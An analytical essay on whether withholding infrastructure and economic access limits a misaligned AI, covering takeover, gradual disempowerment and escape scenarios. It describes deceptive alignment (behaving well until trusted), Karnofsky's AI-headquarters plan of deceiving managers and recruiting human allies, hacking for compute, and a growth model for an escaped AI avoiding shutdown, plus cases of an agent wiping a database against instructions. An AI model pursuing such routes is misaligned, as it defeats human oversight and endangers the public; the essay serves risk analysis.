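# Whether Limited Integration into the Economy Constrains a Misaligned AI

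## What it means for AI to have access to the economy

AI capabilities have grown faster than companies and governments have given AI systems control of infrastructure, money and machines. Researchers disagree about whether this delay limits the harm a misaligned AI could do. A *misaligned AI* pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend and would reject.

A misaligned AI might aim to black out a region. If the grid operator has connected AI to the controls that open breakers and set generator output, the AI can send harmful commands through access the operator gave it. Otherwise, it needs another route, such as exploiting a flaw in the operator's network, tricking an engineer, or paying somebody to cut a line. On one view, a grid that keeps AI away from its controls is much safer, because the AI could fail or be noticed at each extra step. On another, a capable enough AI would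 manage those steps, so restricting its access would only delay the blackout.

Most real grids fit neither description exactly. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, a guide for the owners of such systems. It divides an industrial network into levels, from sensors and switches at the bottom to the business network at the top. Small predictive models already run inside some controllers near the bottom. Large language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots, are mostly used at the top, sometimes on data copied from the control network. Asking whether an operator has connected AI is therefore useful only if the question specifies which AI and which part of the network.

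### Misaligned aims and the use of resources

Misalignment can start when a reward doesn't fully match what developers intended. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science for policymakers, describes an experiment in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators without making their answers more correct. A model can also learn the wrong lesson from its training. One agent learned to collect a coin that always sat in the same place; when researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. Neither case is sinister, and misalignment comes in degrees. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes misalignment from loss of control, because people may still control a system with unintended aims if the safeguards around it are good enough,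 and withholding access to the economy is one possible safeguard.

The usual reason for expecting such a system to seek resources is *instrumental convergence*, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in 2012. Money, computing power and staying switched on help with nearly any final aim. An AI that aims to prove theorems and an AI that aims to sell insurance would both get further with more computers, so both have a reason to acquire them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that a thing can be useful to an agent without the agent pursuing it regardless of the consequences. Money would serve many of Thorstad's own goals, but Thorstad also cares about other people and the rule of law, and so wouldn't necessarily rob a bank to get it. An argument for catastrophe must also show that AI systems would pursue power far enough to permanently disempower humanity,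 and Thorstad finds that the leading arguments fail to show this.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) reaches the milder conclusion that instrumental convergence contains some truth but may predict little about most agents. It predicts more about those with "a good shot at attaining absolute or near-absolute power". This exception matters for the grid and similar systems because an AI's chance of attaining such power depends partly on what it can reach. Wider integration could therefore strengthen an AI's motive to seek power as well as give it the means.

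Current models show little power-seeking unprompted. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) put seven leading models in charge of a simulated Linux machine, ran 2,800 tasks, and looked for actions beyond what each task required. For example, a power-seeking model asked to create a user who could only read the system logs would also give itself administrator rights without a password. After correcting for false positives from the automated judges, they estimated rates of power-seeking from 0 to about 5 percent, depending on the model. The tasks were routine and at most 25 turns long, so we can't infer much from them about how an AI would behave if it had a great deal to gain.

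### The five components of integration

*Integration* is the extent to which AI systems have access, authority and working roles in the economy, and to which others depend on them. It has at least five components, which can vary independently.

Digital access is the ability to read or change things on computers. The California grid operator, CAISO, uses AI agents (AI models with tools that let them act) to review requests to take power plants and lines out of service. Khuhro reports in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* that the agents analyse more than 500 such requests in under eight minutes each night, and that human reviewers keep final authority. Khuhro works for OATI, the vendor that built the system, and so has an interest in describing it favourably. By Khuhro's account, the agents have digital access to much of the western grid's planning but no authority over it.

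Access to money is also separate from other kinds of access. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) catalogues tools that let agents send cryptocurrency or place trades. An agent whose only tool was a cryptocurrency wallet could spend everything in it but could not open a file or operate a circuit breaker. An AI can also have physical control without money. The small predictive models that CISA and its partners describe inside industrial controllers help balance load on physical equipment but have no money to spend.

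Decision authority is the power to decide what happens. A utility manager who always follows a chatbot's advice on which plants to repair first has handed over some of it, even if the chatbot can't log in to any company system. Formal arrangements don't reliably show who holds this authority. Argonne National Laboratory presents its GridMind assistant as a co-pilot that explains outcomes to grid operators, which leaves the choice with a person. But according to *SoK* (2026), a review of advanced AI in critical infrastructure, nominal authority may not amount to effective control during an incident, partly because AI systems can act faster than people can check and approve. For example, an operator who has ninety seconds to accept a recommendation that would take an hour to verify has mostly nominal authority.

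The fifth component, dependence, is how much the people around the AI rely on it. CISA and its partners warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skill of running equipment by hand. This could happen even where the AI has only ever given advice. Dependence makes switching the AI off more disruptive, though it doesn't give the AI any new commands to issue. It hardly matters for an AI that aims to cause one blackout, but it may matter more than any login for one that aims to stay in operation.

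### Granted access, acquired access and human intermediaries

*Granted access* is access to a system, account, machine or sum of money that people deliberately give an AI. *Acquired access* is access that an AI obtains without authorisation, by technical means or by getting a person to provide it. A *human intermediary* is a person who acts for an AI, knowingly or not, such as a hired worker, a persuaded ally or a deceived employee. An intermediary might hand over a password or do the job directly, in which case the AI needs no access to the target. For example, a contractor might cut a transmission line for a client they have never met.

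The line between granted and acquired access is not always clear. An agent might ask for wider access and give a false reason, and someone might approve the request with a click. The system's records would list that access as granted, but it counts as acquired because the agent got it by deception. Modest granted access can also be a *foothold*, a first point of access from which an AI can obtain more. An agent with an account on a utility's planning software has a possible foothold in the business network, whether or not anyone at the utility recognized it.

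Much of the dispute is about how much weight to give access that an AI acquires beyond what its operators gave it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists conditions for losing control of AI, including deployment in settings where systems "have or can gain" the access needed to cause harm. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, likewise count access that a system gets "through humans or independently". If such access counts, operators can't tell how exposed they are just by listing what they have connected.

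An *affordance* is a resource or opportunity in an AI system's environment that lets it affect the world, such as an email account. A *permission* is an authorisation to use an affordance in a given way, such as reading mail but not sending it. Stix and colleagues point out that each needs the other. For example, permission to publish on a website is useless to a system that can't reach the site. *Least privilege* is the security principle that a user or program gets only the permissions its task requires. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, extends this principle to "processes acting on behalf of users", which fits AI agents.

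An agent's access is hard to determine because a general-purpose tool can reach many things. In Stein's example, ChatGPT can reach a user's Google Drive files through a dedicated Drive tool, through a browser with the user's login, or through code execution with an access token. An administrator who removes the Drive tool may therefore leave the other two routes open. Telling an agent not to do something also does not remove its ability to do it. Stix and colleagues cite a coding agent that wiped an entire production database after explicit instructions to change nothing.

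### Accident, takeover and extinction

A serious but recoverable accident requires the least access. A single misplaced permission can cause one, even if the AI has no plan, breaks into nothing and isn't misaligned. Small examples include the wiped database and a shopping agent that bought goods without asking, when its user had told it only to find the cheapest option. Stix and colleagues call events of this size deviations and set their upper limit at about $1.4 billion in losses, a threshold they adapt from a US government assessment of national-level risks. A similar mistake in a power grid's dispatch system could exceed that limit, though people would still restore the power. The case for withholding access is simple here, because an agent without write access to the dispatch system can't break it by mistake.

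A *takeover* is an outcome in which AI systems hold decisive power and people cannot take it back. Causing a blackout falls well short of this, because the AI would have to keep running while people tried to stop it, and that takes a lot of equipment. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), on emergency response, lists what an advanced AI would need to function worldwide: data centres, networks, autonomous robots, production, and power generation and distribution. Some of these alone might keep it running in one region. The AI could hold power with far less automation if enough people kept working for it, willingly or under threat.

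Extinction differs from takeover in the kind of access an AI would need, not only the amount. An AI that relies on people to mine, ship and repair things would lose that support if it killed them. If it aimed to survive, it would first need to be part of a *self-sufficient AI*, meaning a population of AI systems, with chips, power and robots, that could maintain and copy itself without human labour. An AI that did not aim to survive would need only the means to kill everyone, but those are also hard to obtain. A RAND Corporation scientist argues in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that extinction would not be easy to bring about, while acknowledging that AI researchers in surveys call it plausible.

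### The position in December 2026

As of December 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and more than a billion people use AI. As recently as February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* described agents that reliably failed on longer tasks and lost track of their progress. Physical and institutional roles have changed more slowly. Stein found that most of the tools developers publish for agents are for software work. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* reports that building AI for the energy sector takes longer and involves more deliberation than in many other industries. CAISO's pilot began with several months of listening sessions with more than 200 grid operators. CISA and its partners advise owners to limit AI's active control of industrial equipment without a human in the loop, and write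 that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions there. Some of the lag is therefore deliberate, and owners could reverse it. CAISO's system has already gone from pilot to production.

### What each kind of evidence can answer

Arguments like Bostrom's and Thorstad's identify the assumptions a conclusion needs, but not which of them are true. In scenario studies, analysts work through what an AI would need to operate without people. These studies help assess takeover and extinction, which nobody can test by experiment. Counts of agents' tools and surveys of critical sectors can measure granted access quite precisely, but they do not measure acquired access.

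Controlled tests provide evidence about acquired access because researchers can watch whether a model obtains computing power or gets past a barrier, but the tests lack realism. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 studies of abilities and tendencies that could lead to loss of control, covering systems available up to mid-2025. They judged the case "weakly plausible", a grade that describes the strength of the evidence, not a probability. The two available studies of autonomous replication, an AI's ability to copy itself onto new machines, had conflicting results. None of the 19 studies scored high on whether its results would carry over to real deployment. Uuk and colleagues suspect that no responsible researcher could run a test of the most dangerous abilities that was realistic enough to score high.

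Incidents are more realistic evidence than tests. A case in which an AI entered a company's systems without permission proves that this route exists. But investigators can only study incidents that somebody noticed, so the record would omit a system that hid its tracks well. Experiments on persuasion, and cases of people who have worked for AI systems or become emotionally attached to them, are evidence about how an AI could gain access through people. An operator can't close that route by changing the AI's permissions.

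## The case that withholding access limits a misaligned AI

People who think limited integration makes AI safer usually give several reasons. These rest on different premises, so some could hold while others fail. In a variation on the earlier example, a misaligned AI aims to black out a region, but the grid operator has given AI no access to its controls.

### Six ways that missing access could help

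An AI with no account on a utility's network has to break in from outside. The case for withholding access assumes that breaking in is harder than moving around once inside. Removing accounts also helps only if it removes the ones useful to the AI. Cutting the number of agents from forty to four achieves little if one of the remaining four uses a browser logged in as an administrator.

An AI with no budget can't pay a contractor to sabotage infrastructure, and one with no spare computers has nowhere to run copies of itself. This argument assumes that the AI needs more money or computing power than it already has and can't easily earn or steal it. The argument is weakest at the companies that build AI, where models already run on huge collections of chips, however little AI is integrated into the rest of the economy.

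The AI may also have no machines to act through. For example, software can't open a breaker that works only by hand. A lack of machines limits an AI more than a ban on using them, because an AI might steal the password to a fleet of robots that already exists. But the lack of machines protects people only if they refuse to do the physical work for the AI.

When little depends on an AI, people can switch it off with little disruption. If a utility uses AI only to draft reports, a manager who notices something odd can shut it down that afternoon and put up with late reports. But shutdown works only if somebody notices the problem and the AI has not copied itself elsewhere, and low dependence ensures neither. People's authority over the AI might also become merely nominal. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes two independent ways this could happen: gradual drift across society, and a single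 AI that treats human override as an obstacle to manage.

Unusual AI activity is easier to spot where AI activity is rare. A single AI agent's login is enough to raise an alarm on a control network that bars agents, but the same login looks ordinary on a network where a thousand agents log in every night. Detection still requires that somebody is watching and that the AI's activity looks different from the staff's, which it might not if the AI uses an engineer's stolen password.

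Slow integration also gives institutions time to write rules, train inspectors and repair old software. The benefit depends on how they use that time. An operator that changes nothing for a year while AI gets much better at hacking will end the year less safe, even if it gave AI no new access.

### How much one missing access is worth

If an operator gives an AI a login to the system that dispatches power, the AI is certain to have access. If the operator withholds the login, the AI may still get access another way, with probability *a*. Withholding the login therefore lowers the chance of access by 1 − *a*.

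Withholding the login cuts the risk through it to a twentieth if *a* is 0.05, but leaves four fifths of the risk if *a* is 0.8. For example, suppose an AI that holds the login has a 2% chance of causing a blackout with it. Withholding the login lowers the risk to 0.1% in the first case and 1.6% in the second.

The value of *a* should be estimated for a misaligned AI that wants the access. An average over all agents would be far too low, because most would never try to break in. Nobody has measured *a* for a real dispatch system, and it probably rises as AI becomes more capable. Much of the disagreement about withholding access is about whether *a* is closer to 0.05 or to 0.8, and how long it will stay there.

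Causing a blackout would usually take more than one login. The AI might have to enter the business network, cross into the control network, gain the authority to open breakers, and keep the operators from closing them again. If each step has a 50% chance of success and the steps are independent, the chance of completing all four is about 6% (0.5⁴), so barriers that each fail half the time would together stop most attempts.

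The steps may not be independent, though. If half of all advanced models could manage all four steps and the other half could manage none, the chance of completing all four would be 50%. The AI may also have several routes to the same result. With five independent routes at 6% each, at least one would succeed about 27% of the time.

The figure of 6% also assumes that the AI gets only one attempt at each step. If it can instead keep trying until somebody catches it, and each attempt succeeds with probability *s* while the operator catches a fraction *c* of the failures, the AI gets through a step with probability *s* / (*s* + (1 − *s*)*c*). With *s* at 0.5, the AI has about a 20% chance of completing all four steps if the operator catches half of the failed attempts. That chance rises to about 68% if the operator catches only one in ten, so the same number of barriers constrains the AI much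 less when they are poorly monitored.

### *AI as Normal Technology*

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in detail that AI's role in the economy will stay well behind its capabilities. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, whose effects were enormous but took decades to arrive.

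*AI as Normal Technology* divides progress into stages. *Invention* is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models, and *innovation* turns these methods into products. *Adoption* is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. *Diffusion* is the wider social process through which use spreads, often with changes to organisations, laws and norms. In Narayanan's slides of the same title, each stage has its own measure. Methods are measured by benchmarks, products by studies of how much they help professionals, early adoption by surveys, and the later changes by economic indicators. A record benchmark score is therefore evidence about invention, but provides little evidence about how much of the economy AI runs.

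Each stage can be slow for its own reasons. Electricity did not raise measured productivity until nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners first had to rearrange their buildings and workforces around it. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, mastered chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through repeated practice, but they took more than two decades because each round had to be safe enough for real roads.

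Narayanan and Kapoor expect safety-critical uses to spread especially slowly. They earlier listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit another crime. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques, and none used transformers, the design behind today's chatbots. Bad experiences help explain this caution. A sepsis prediction tool from the health records company Epic looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

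The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, expects much faster change. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, it objects that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious adopters, when the most aggressive ones set the pace. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly bypassing their institutions. It also argues that the adopters who matter most are AI companies, governments and armed forces.

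Both accounts could be right about the same hospital, which may keep AI away from its drug pumps while its doctors follow a chatbot's advice. The disagreement matters more for AI companies and armed forces, where a misaligned AI might do the most harm. The evidence of slow diffusion has little bearing on either, because AI companies adopt their own models quickly and Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis.

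Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. They accept that AI capabilities are likely to increase indefinitely, but argue that capability leads to a loss of control only if it first turns into power, which they think people can prevent. Those who worry about superintelligence tend to doubt this, so they concentrate on making powerful systems behave well. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather limit the systems' power through least privilege, audits, reversible actions, and automatic cut-offs like those stock markets adopted after the 2010 Flash Crash.

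They think *a* in the calculation can stay low, partly because they believe AI won't be meaningfully more capable than people who have AI to help them. They also predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. If this prediction is wrong, a misaligned AI could persuade the grid operator's staff to reveal their passwords, and *a* could be high even where the technical barriers are good.

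Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restate much of this position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, while expecting capabilities to keep improving quickly. They chart responses to AI by how seriously people take its potential to transform society and how seriously they take the bottlenecks that slow its effects, and they place themselves high on both axes. They still expect human and organisational change to limit the pace of those effects more than progress in capabilities does. They treat alignment as one defence among many and want a central role for resilience, which Narayanan and Kapoor had described as the capacity to deal with harm.

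Kapoor and colleagues write that slowing change "can buy valuable time", but they object to preserving the status quo for its own sake. They ask, for example, whether drug testing could be made faster so that patients benefit sooner from AI's discoveries. This is a problem for anyone who relies on bottlenecks for safety, because slow approvals and cautious managers hold back useful AI as well as misaligned AI, and people will have good reasons to remove some of these obstacles.

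### What both camps would withhold

In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement in Asterisk with three of the people who wrote *AI 2027*. The statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, opposes giving current AI systems autonomous control over critical systems such as data centres, nuclear weapons, technology companies and government decision-making. The signatories want people to treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and to give none of them enough power to cause a catastrophe if it is.

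The access they agree to withhold is quite narrow. In the same statement, they call the diffusion of AI "generally good", partly because defenders can use AI against cyberattacks and other threats.

Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with the *AI 2027* writers about how long such limits will work. They think controls other than alignment will help manage the effects of AI. The *AI 2027* writers agree about weaker systems, but expect these controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, so they would expect *a* to rise towards 1. They also think it may eventually make sense to give AI important responsibilities once there is rigorous evidence that it is aligned or adequately controlled, which they say nobody is close to providing.

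### Gradual disempowerment

The concern so far has been that a misaligned AI could exploit its integration into the economy. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that integration could itself cause people to lose control, even if no AI seeks power.

Kulveit and colleagues start by observing that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well. They think this is partly because people steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but more because the systems need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Even a dictator depends on security forces that could refuse an order.

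AI could remove the need for human labor one task at a time. Firms that replace staff with cheaper, faster AI gain on rivals that insist on close human oversight. As wages shrink, people have less to spend, and companies have less reason to make what people want. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI profits has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states funded by oil, whose rulers depend less on their citizens.

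Culture could change in a similar way. Harmful ideologies have so far had a limit, because a movement that ruins its followers eventually runs out of them. If AI systems produced and spread most ideas, a movement could continue after the people it harmed were gone.

A healthy system may not correct a failing one. If the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, for instance, citizens would depend on the state for their living, and the state would no longer need their taxes. Companies that profit from AI could also spend some of the money on lobbying for fewer restrictions. In the milder outcome, people would stay comfortable but lose their influence over where society goes. In the worse one, AI-run businesses would outbid them for land and energy, and they would struggle to meet basic needs.

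*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, predicts that workers will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with autonomous AI. If these teams outcompete other workers because they are more efficient, but defer too much to the AI, important work could drift away from human values even while people still hold all the jobs.

Critics doubt that everyone would lose power. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on an online forum, argues that people would still own the capital. If AI systems don't earn wages, all the income goes to human owners, and if they do, governments can tax those wages. Political leaders and the heads of AI companies could end up with nearly all the power, which is a serious danger but not an AI takeover. The post gives a rough guess that, if AI is well aligned, all humans losing power is about ten times less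 likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment. It also argues that a slow process would give people time to understand it and respond.

Kulveit replied in the comments that property rights depend on a state to enforce them, and that formal power can become empty. For example, British officials do many things in the name of the king, who has little say in them. Another commenter answered that kings lost much of their power through rebellions and executions, which looks more like a conventional takeover than a quiet, gradual decline.

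People might also resist. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for leaving out people who challenge the AI systems. *How to Count AIs* (2026), on legal liability for AI agents, notes that humans will still be able to vote and to regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues also expect elections to continue, but doubt that votes would matter much once the state could function and prevent protests without its citizens' help. I think this is the weakest part of their account, since voters could act long before that point.

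If integration stays low, the process hardly starts, because firms still need workers and governments still need taxpayers. The calculation with *a* doesn't apply here, because a country would still need its people even if an AI stole a password to gain access.

Integration might not stay low. Kulveit and colleagues suggest mandatory human oversight of critical decisions and limits on AI ownership of assets, but expect such measures to be mostly "stopgaps". The more money a limit costs, the stronger the incentive to get around it, and countries that adopt one could fall behind those that don't. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise puts much of the remedy outside the AI models, in managing how society integrates AI and in meeting people's needs.

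### If the AI waits until people trust it

Most of the six mechanisms weaken if a misaligned AI behaves well until it has the access it wants. Uuk and colleagues summarise an argument that such an AI might arise because training on human feedback could encourage models to develop unintended goals, and to exploit flaws in their rewards while aware of their own situation. Such a model could work out that behaving well for now serves its goals.

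Narayanan and Kapoor expect any AI to prove itself in less important work before it gets access to consequential decisions. Their example is a robot that has to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips, people will shut it down and redesign it. Such a test would catch an AI that takes instructions too literally, but a patient misaligned AI would obey the traffic laws, pay for the paperclips and pass.

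Narayanan and Kapoor discuss this possibility, known as *deceptive alignment*, and call deception "a mere engineering problem", though an important one. Developers can examine a model's internal workings, other AI systems can help detect deception, and many defences are outside the model. These measures are sensible, but the first two protect the grid only if they reveal the deception before the operator trusts the AI. By this stage, the system's safety depends more on detecting deception than on withholding access.

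To cover this, the calculation needs another term, *g*, the chance that good behaviour persuades the operator to grant access. The AI then gets access with probability *g* + (1 − *g*)*a*. If *g* is 0.9 and *a* is 0.05, that probability is about 0.9. A barrier that would stop 95% of break-ins therefore makes little difference, because the operator will probably grant access anyway.

Waiting helps a misaligned AI most by making it harder to switch off, since people come to depend on it during the years of good behaviour. Waiting also makes its unusual activity harder to spot, because it does nothing unusual while agents are rare, and they may be everywhere by the time it acts. Limits on footholds and budgets still work if operators don't relax them as a reward for good conduct. Under strict least privilege, an agent that writes reports would get no access to the breakers even after ten faultless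 years, because its task doesn't require it.

A lack of machines is a stronger limit than a lack of trust, because an AI that gains people's trust still needs robots. But it only delays an AI that can wait for people to build them. The most robust benefit is the time institutions gain, because an AI that waits gives them more of it. Waiting is also risky for the AI, because its developer may retrain or replace it before anyone trusts it with much. Unless it expects its successor to share its aims, it has a reason to act early, while it has little access and people can still switch it off with little disruption.

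## The case that a capable AI could get access for itself

An AI that acts before people trust it must find its own machines, money and helpers. Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a capable enough AI could do this, however little access people had given it. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AI no smarter than people could do it too, if there were enough copies. If they are right, the chance that an AI without a login gets into the grid some other way (*a*) is closer to 0.8 than to 0.05.

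### Bostrom's substitutes for granted access

Chapter 6 of *Superintelligence* describes six abilities that would help an AI gain power: improving its own intelligence, planning strategy, manipulating people, hacking, researching new technology, and earning money. Most of them could get the AI something that people would otherwise have to give it. An AI on an isolated computer could persuade its keepers to connect it to the internet, or exploit a flaw and connect itself. It could steal computing power and money by hacking, or earn money online and rent computers. To get physical work done, it could pay or persuade people, or take over robots and automated laboratories.

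One of these abilities can also lead to others. An AI that was good only at AI research could use it to develop social skills. A developer who found that a new model had poor social skills could therefore be reassured only temporarily.

Bostrom imagines a takeover in four phases. First, researchers build an AI that helps to improve itself. It then becomes better at this than they are, and its abilities grow very quickly. Next, it prepares in secret, pretending to cooperate while it gathers resources. Finally, it acts openly once people can no longer stop it. Existing integration into the economy would matter mainly during the secret phase. Bostrom accepts that cloud computing, drones, automated factories and electronic payments might speed up an AI's rise, but doubts that they would change the outcome. On this view, a superintelligence's power lies in its thinking, and one cooperative person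 could probably do all the physical work it needs until it can build its own machines.

Bostrom illustrates this with a scenario from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk. In it, an AI designs molecules that assemble into microscopic machines, orders the ingredients from commercial laboratories, and uses payment, blackmail or deception to get one person to mix them. The scenario depends on the AI designing machines that work without years of experiments, which takes far more than the ordinary human skill needed to trick someone.

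Bostrom calls these abilities "superpowers". According to *Superintelligence 8*, a set of reading-group notes on the chapter, an ability counts as one only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. An AI with the hacking superpower would therefore beat the grid operator's security staff, every firm they could hire, and all the AI tools those people use, so lacking a login wouldn't stop it. It is harder to say whether the lack of a login would stop an AI that is merely better than most professionals, which is also the kind an operator is likely to face first.

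The computer scientist Ernest Davis, quoted in the same notes, doubts that a large gain in intelligence must bring a similarly large gain in power. Brains grew a great deal during the evolution leading up to humans, without a comparable increase in power. Bostrom compares people facing a superintelligence to mice facing people, and Davis asks whether people might be more like mice facing an elephant. A related doubt in the notes is that humans became powerful mostly by storing knowledge and passing it on. But AI systems can store and share what they learn much faster than people can, which makes this doubt less reassuring.

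### Karnofsky's two worlds

Karnofsky supposes AIs that can do anything a person can do while working remotely from a computer, so his argument doesn't need superintelligence. He assumes for the sake of argument that these AIs want to defeat humanity and will coordinate to do it. He then asks whether they could succeed, both in a world where people deploy AI widely and in one where they hold back.

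In the scenario where AI is widely deployed, AIs advise executives and run cars, robots and perhaps military drones. They mostly behave well while they wait for a chance to win. A few incidents occur, but people go on using AI. These AIs already have access because people granted it. Their weakness is that most of their servers are in a few places, which people could shut down or attack.

Misaligned AIs would need what Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters", a property where they can run servers and build equipment without anyone being able to switch them off. Human allies could rent the servers and buy the land in their own names. Some allies might act under threat, and others in return for a promise of good treatment later. AIs could also exploit security flaws in their own company's servers, so that managers believed the AIs were hard at work for the company while the servers were doing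 something else. AIs that already operated drones could defend a site, or make a deal with a government.

From a headquarters, the AIs could earn money, buy more computers, and develop weapons. Governments might hesitate to attack if the headquarters could do serious damage, just as they hesitate to attack many small countries. They might also be unsure how serious the threat was. Shutting down every suspicious AI elsewhere would also deprive people of the use of their own servers and robots.

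In the other world, people deliberately limit human-level AI to a tiny portion of the available computing power. Karnofsky, borrowing a phrase from the AI risk researcher Carl Shulman, describes this world as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". Anyone who could buy or rent many chips could run many AIs, which would earn money and do research that paid for more AIs. A single AI might hack into enough servers to run a few copies of itself, recruit a few people, and start trading on financial markets. To an outsider, this could look like a small investment firm renting computers. Karnofsky thinks this world is in many ways more dangerous, because the escaped AI would have little competition for server space.

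The skills an AI needs depend on how it is deployed, however. With wide deployment, AIs already have servers, robots and colleagues, so they mainly need to coordinate and deceive. A single AI in a slow deployment must break into computers, support itself and stay hidden with almost no help. Slow deployment doesn't rule out Karnofsky's route, but an AI needs more skill to take it.

### How many copies there could be

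Karnofsky's estimate of the number of copies starts from the fact that training a model takes far more computing than running it. A developer that has just trained a human-level AI could use the same chips to run a great many copies. Karnofsky assumed 10³⁰ operations for training and 10¹⁴ operations a second for each copy:

10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years of running time.

This is enough for about 300 million copies to work for a year. Karnofsky puts that at more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, and 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. He offered the figures as an illustration in 2022, adapting them from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and assuming that human-level AI would arrive around 2036.

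Based on actual computing capacity, a single developer could run fewer copies. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing used for AI, lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 were equivalent to about 20 million Nvidia H100s, and that OpenAI's share was equivalent to about 1.7 million. One H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so it could run ten of Karnofsky's copies.

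| Computing used | Copies running for a year, at 10¹⁴ operations a second each |
|---|---|
| Karnofsky's assumed training run | about 300 million |
| Largest known training run (Grok 4) | about 160,000 |
| OpenAI's chips, end of 2025 | about 17 million |
| All AI chips sold by the end of 2025 | about 200 million |

The chip figures assume that every chip runs at its peak speed all year. Epoch AI warns in *AI Chip Sales*, which defines the H100-equivalent, that real performance can fall short of the specifications. Some of the chips sold by the end of 2025 were also not yet installed. But the stock keeps growing. Epoch AI estimates in *Data Insights* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter doubles every nine months.

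The hardware needed to run one copy is even less certain. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* includes an alternative estimate that assumes a digital worker needs 10¹⁵ operations a second, a common guess for the human brain. That gives about 100,000 workers, around 500 times fewer than the main estimate. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* includes an October 2026 estimate based on memory instead. By that estimate, the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once using leading models, or billions using efficient open ones. These agents can't yet do everything a remote worker can, so they are not quite the copies Karnofsky had in mind.

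Even the lower estimates amount to a large workforce. *Counting AGIs*, a review of such estimates, points out that a hundred million AIs as productive as typical American workers would be roughly like doubling the US workforce. But an escaped AI would start with only the few chips it could rent or steal, and there is not much spare capacity in 2026. The five best-resourced developers probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, but others were using the rest for things like cloud services and choosing which posts and adverts to show. Epoch AI also reports that the hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30 percent in 2026.

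### A growth example

Whether an escaped AI can spread depends on what its copies earn and what they cost. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that it starts with 10 copies. Each copy earns *w* a month from online work and costs *c* a month in rented computing, and the AI spends everything it earns on more copies. The number of copies then multiplies by *w*/*c* every month, and growing from 10 to a million takes

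ln(100,000) / ln(*w*/*c*) months.

This takes about 28 months if each copy earns 1.5 times its cost, and about 10.5 months if each earns three times its cost. Suppose there is also a fixed chance each month that somebody discovers the operation and shuts all of it down.

| *w*/*c* | Monthly risk of shutdown | Months to reach a million copies | Chance of surviving that long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 10% | 121 | almost zero |
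| 1.5 | 10% | 28 | 5% |
| 3 | 10% | 10.5 | 33% |
| 3 | 25% | 10.5 | 5% |

Doubling *w*/*c* from 1.5 to 3 makes the AI more than six times as likely to reach a million copies, mainly because it spends less time exposed.

Low integration could raise *w*/*c*, which is the dry tinder argument expressed in prices. If AI labour is scarce, a copy that programs as well as a person can charge nearly what a person charges. Where AI is widespread, authorised systems do the same work for little more than the cost of computing, and *w*/*c* falls towards 1. Some of this competition already exists. In an August 2026 survey by Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos, one in five US workers said that AI now does work they once gave to a coworker or contractor. Low integration might also leave more chips idle, which would lower *c*.

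Scarcity could also make the AI easier to catch. If few AIs work online, a small firm that delivers code at all hours and spends its whole income on chips will look odd to its bank or its cloud provider. In the last row of the table, low integration raises *w*/*c* from 1.5 to 3 but also raises the monthly risk of shutdown from 10 to 25 percent, which leaves the AI no better off than before. The risk rises only if somebody is looking, so a country that keeps AI rare but doesn't monitor for such firms could raise *w*/*c* without making shutdown more likely.

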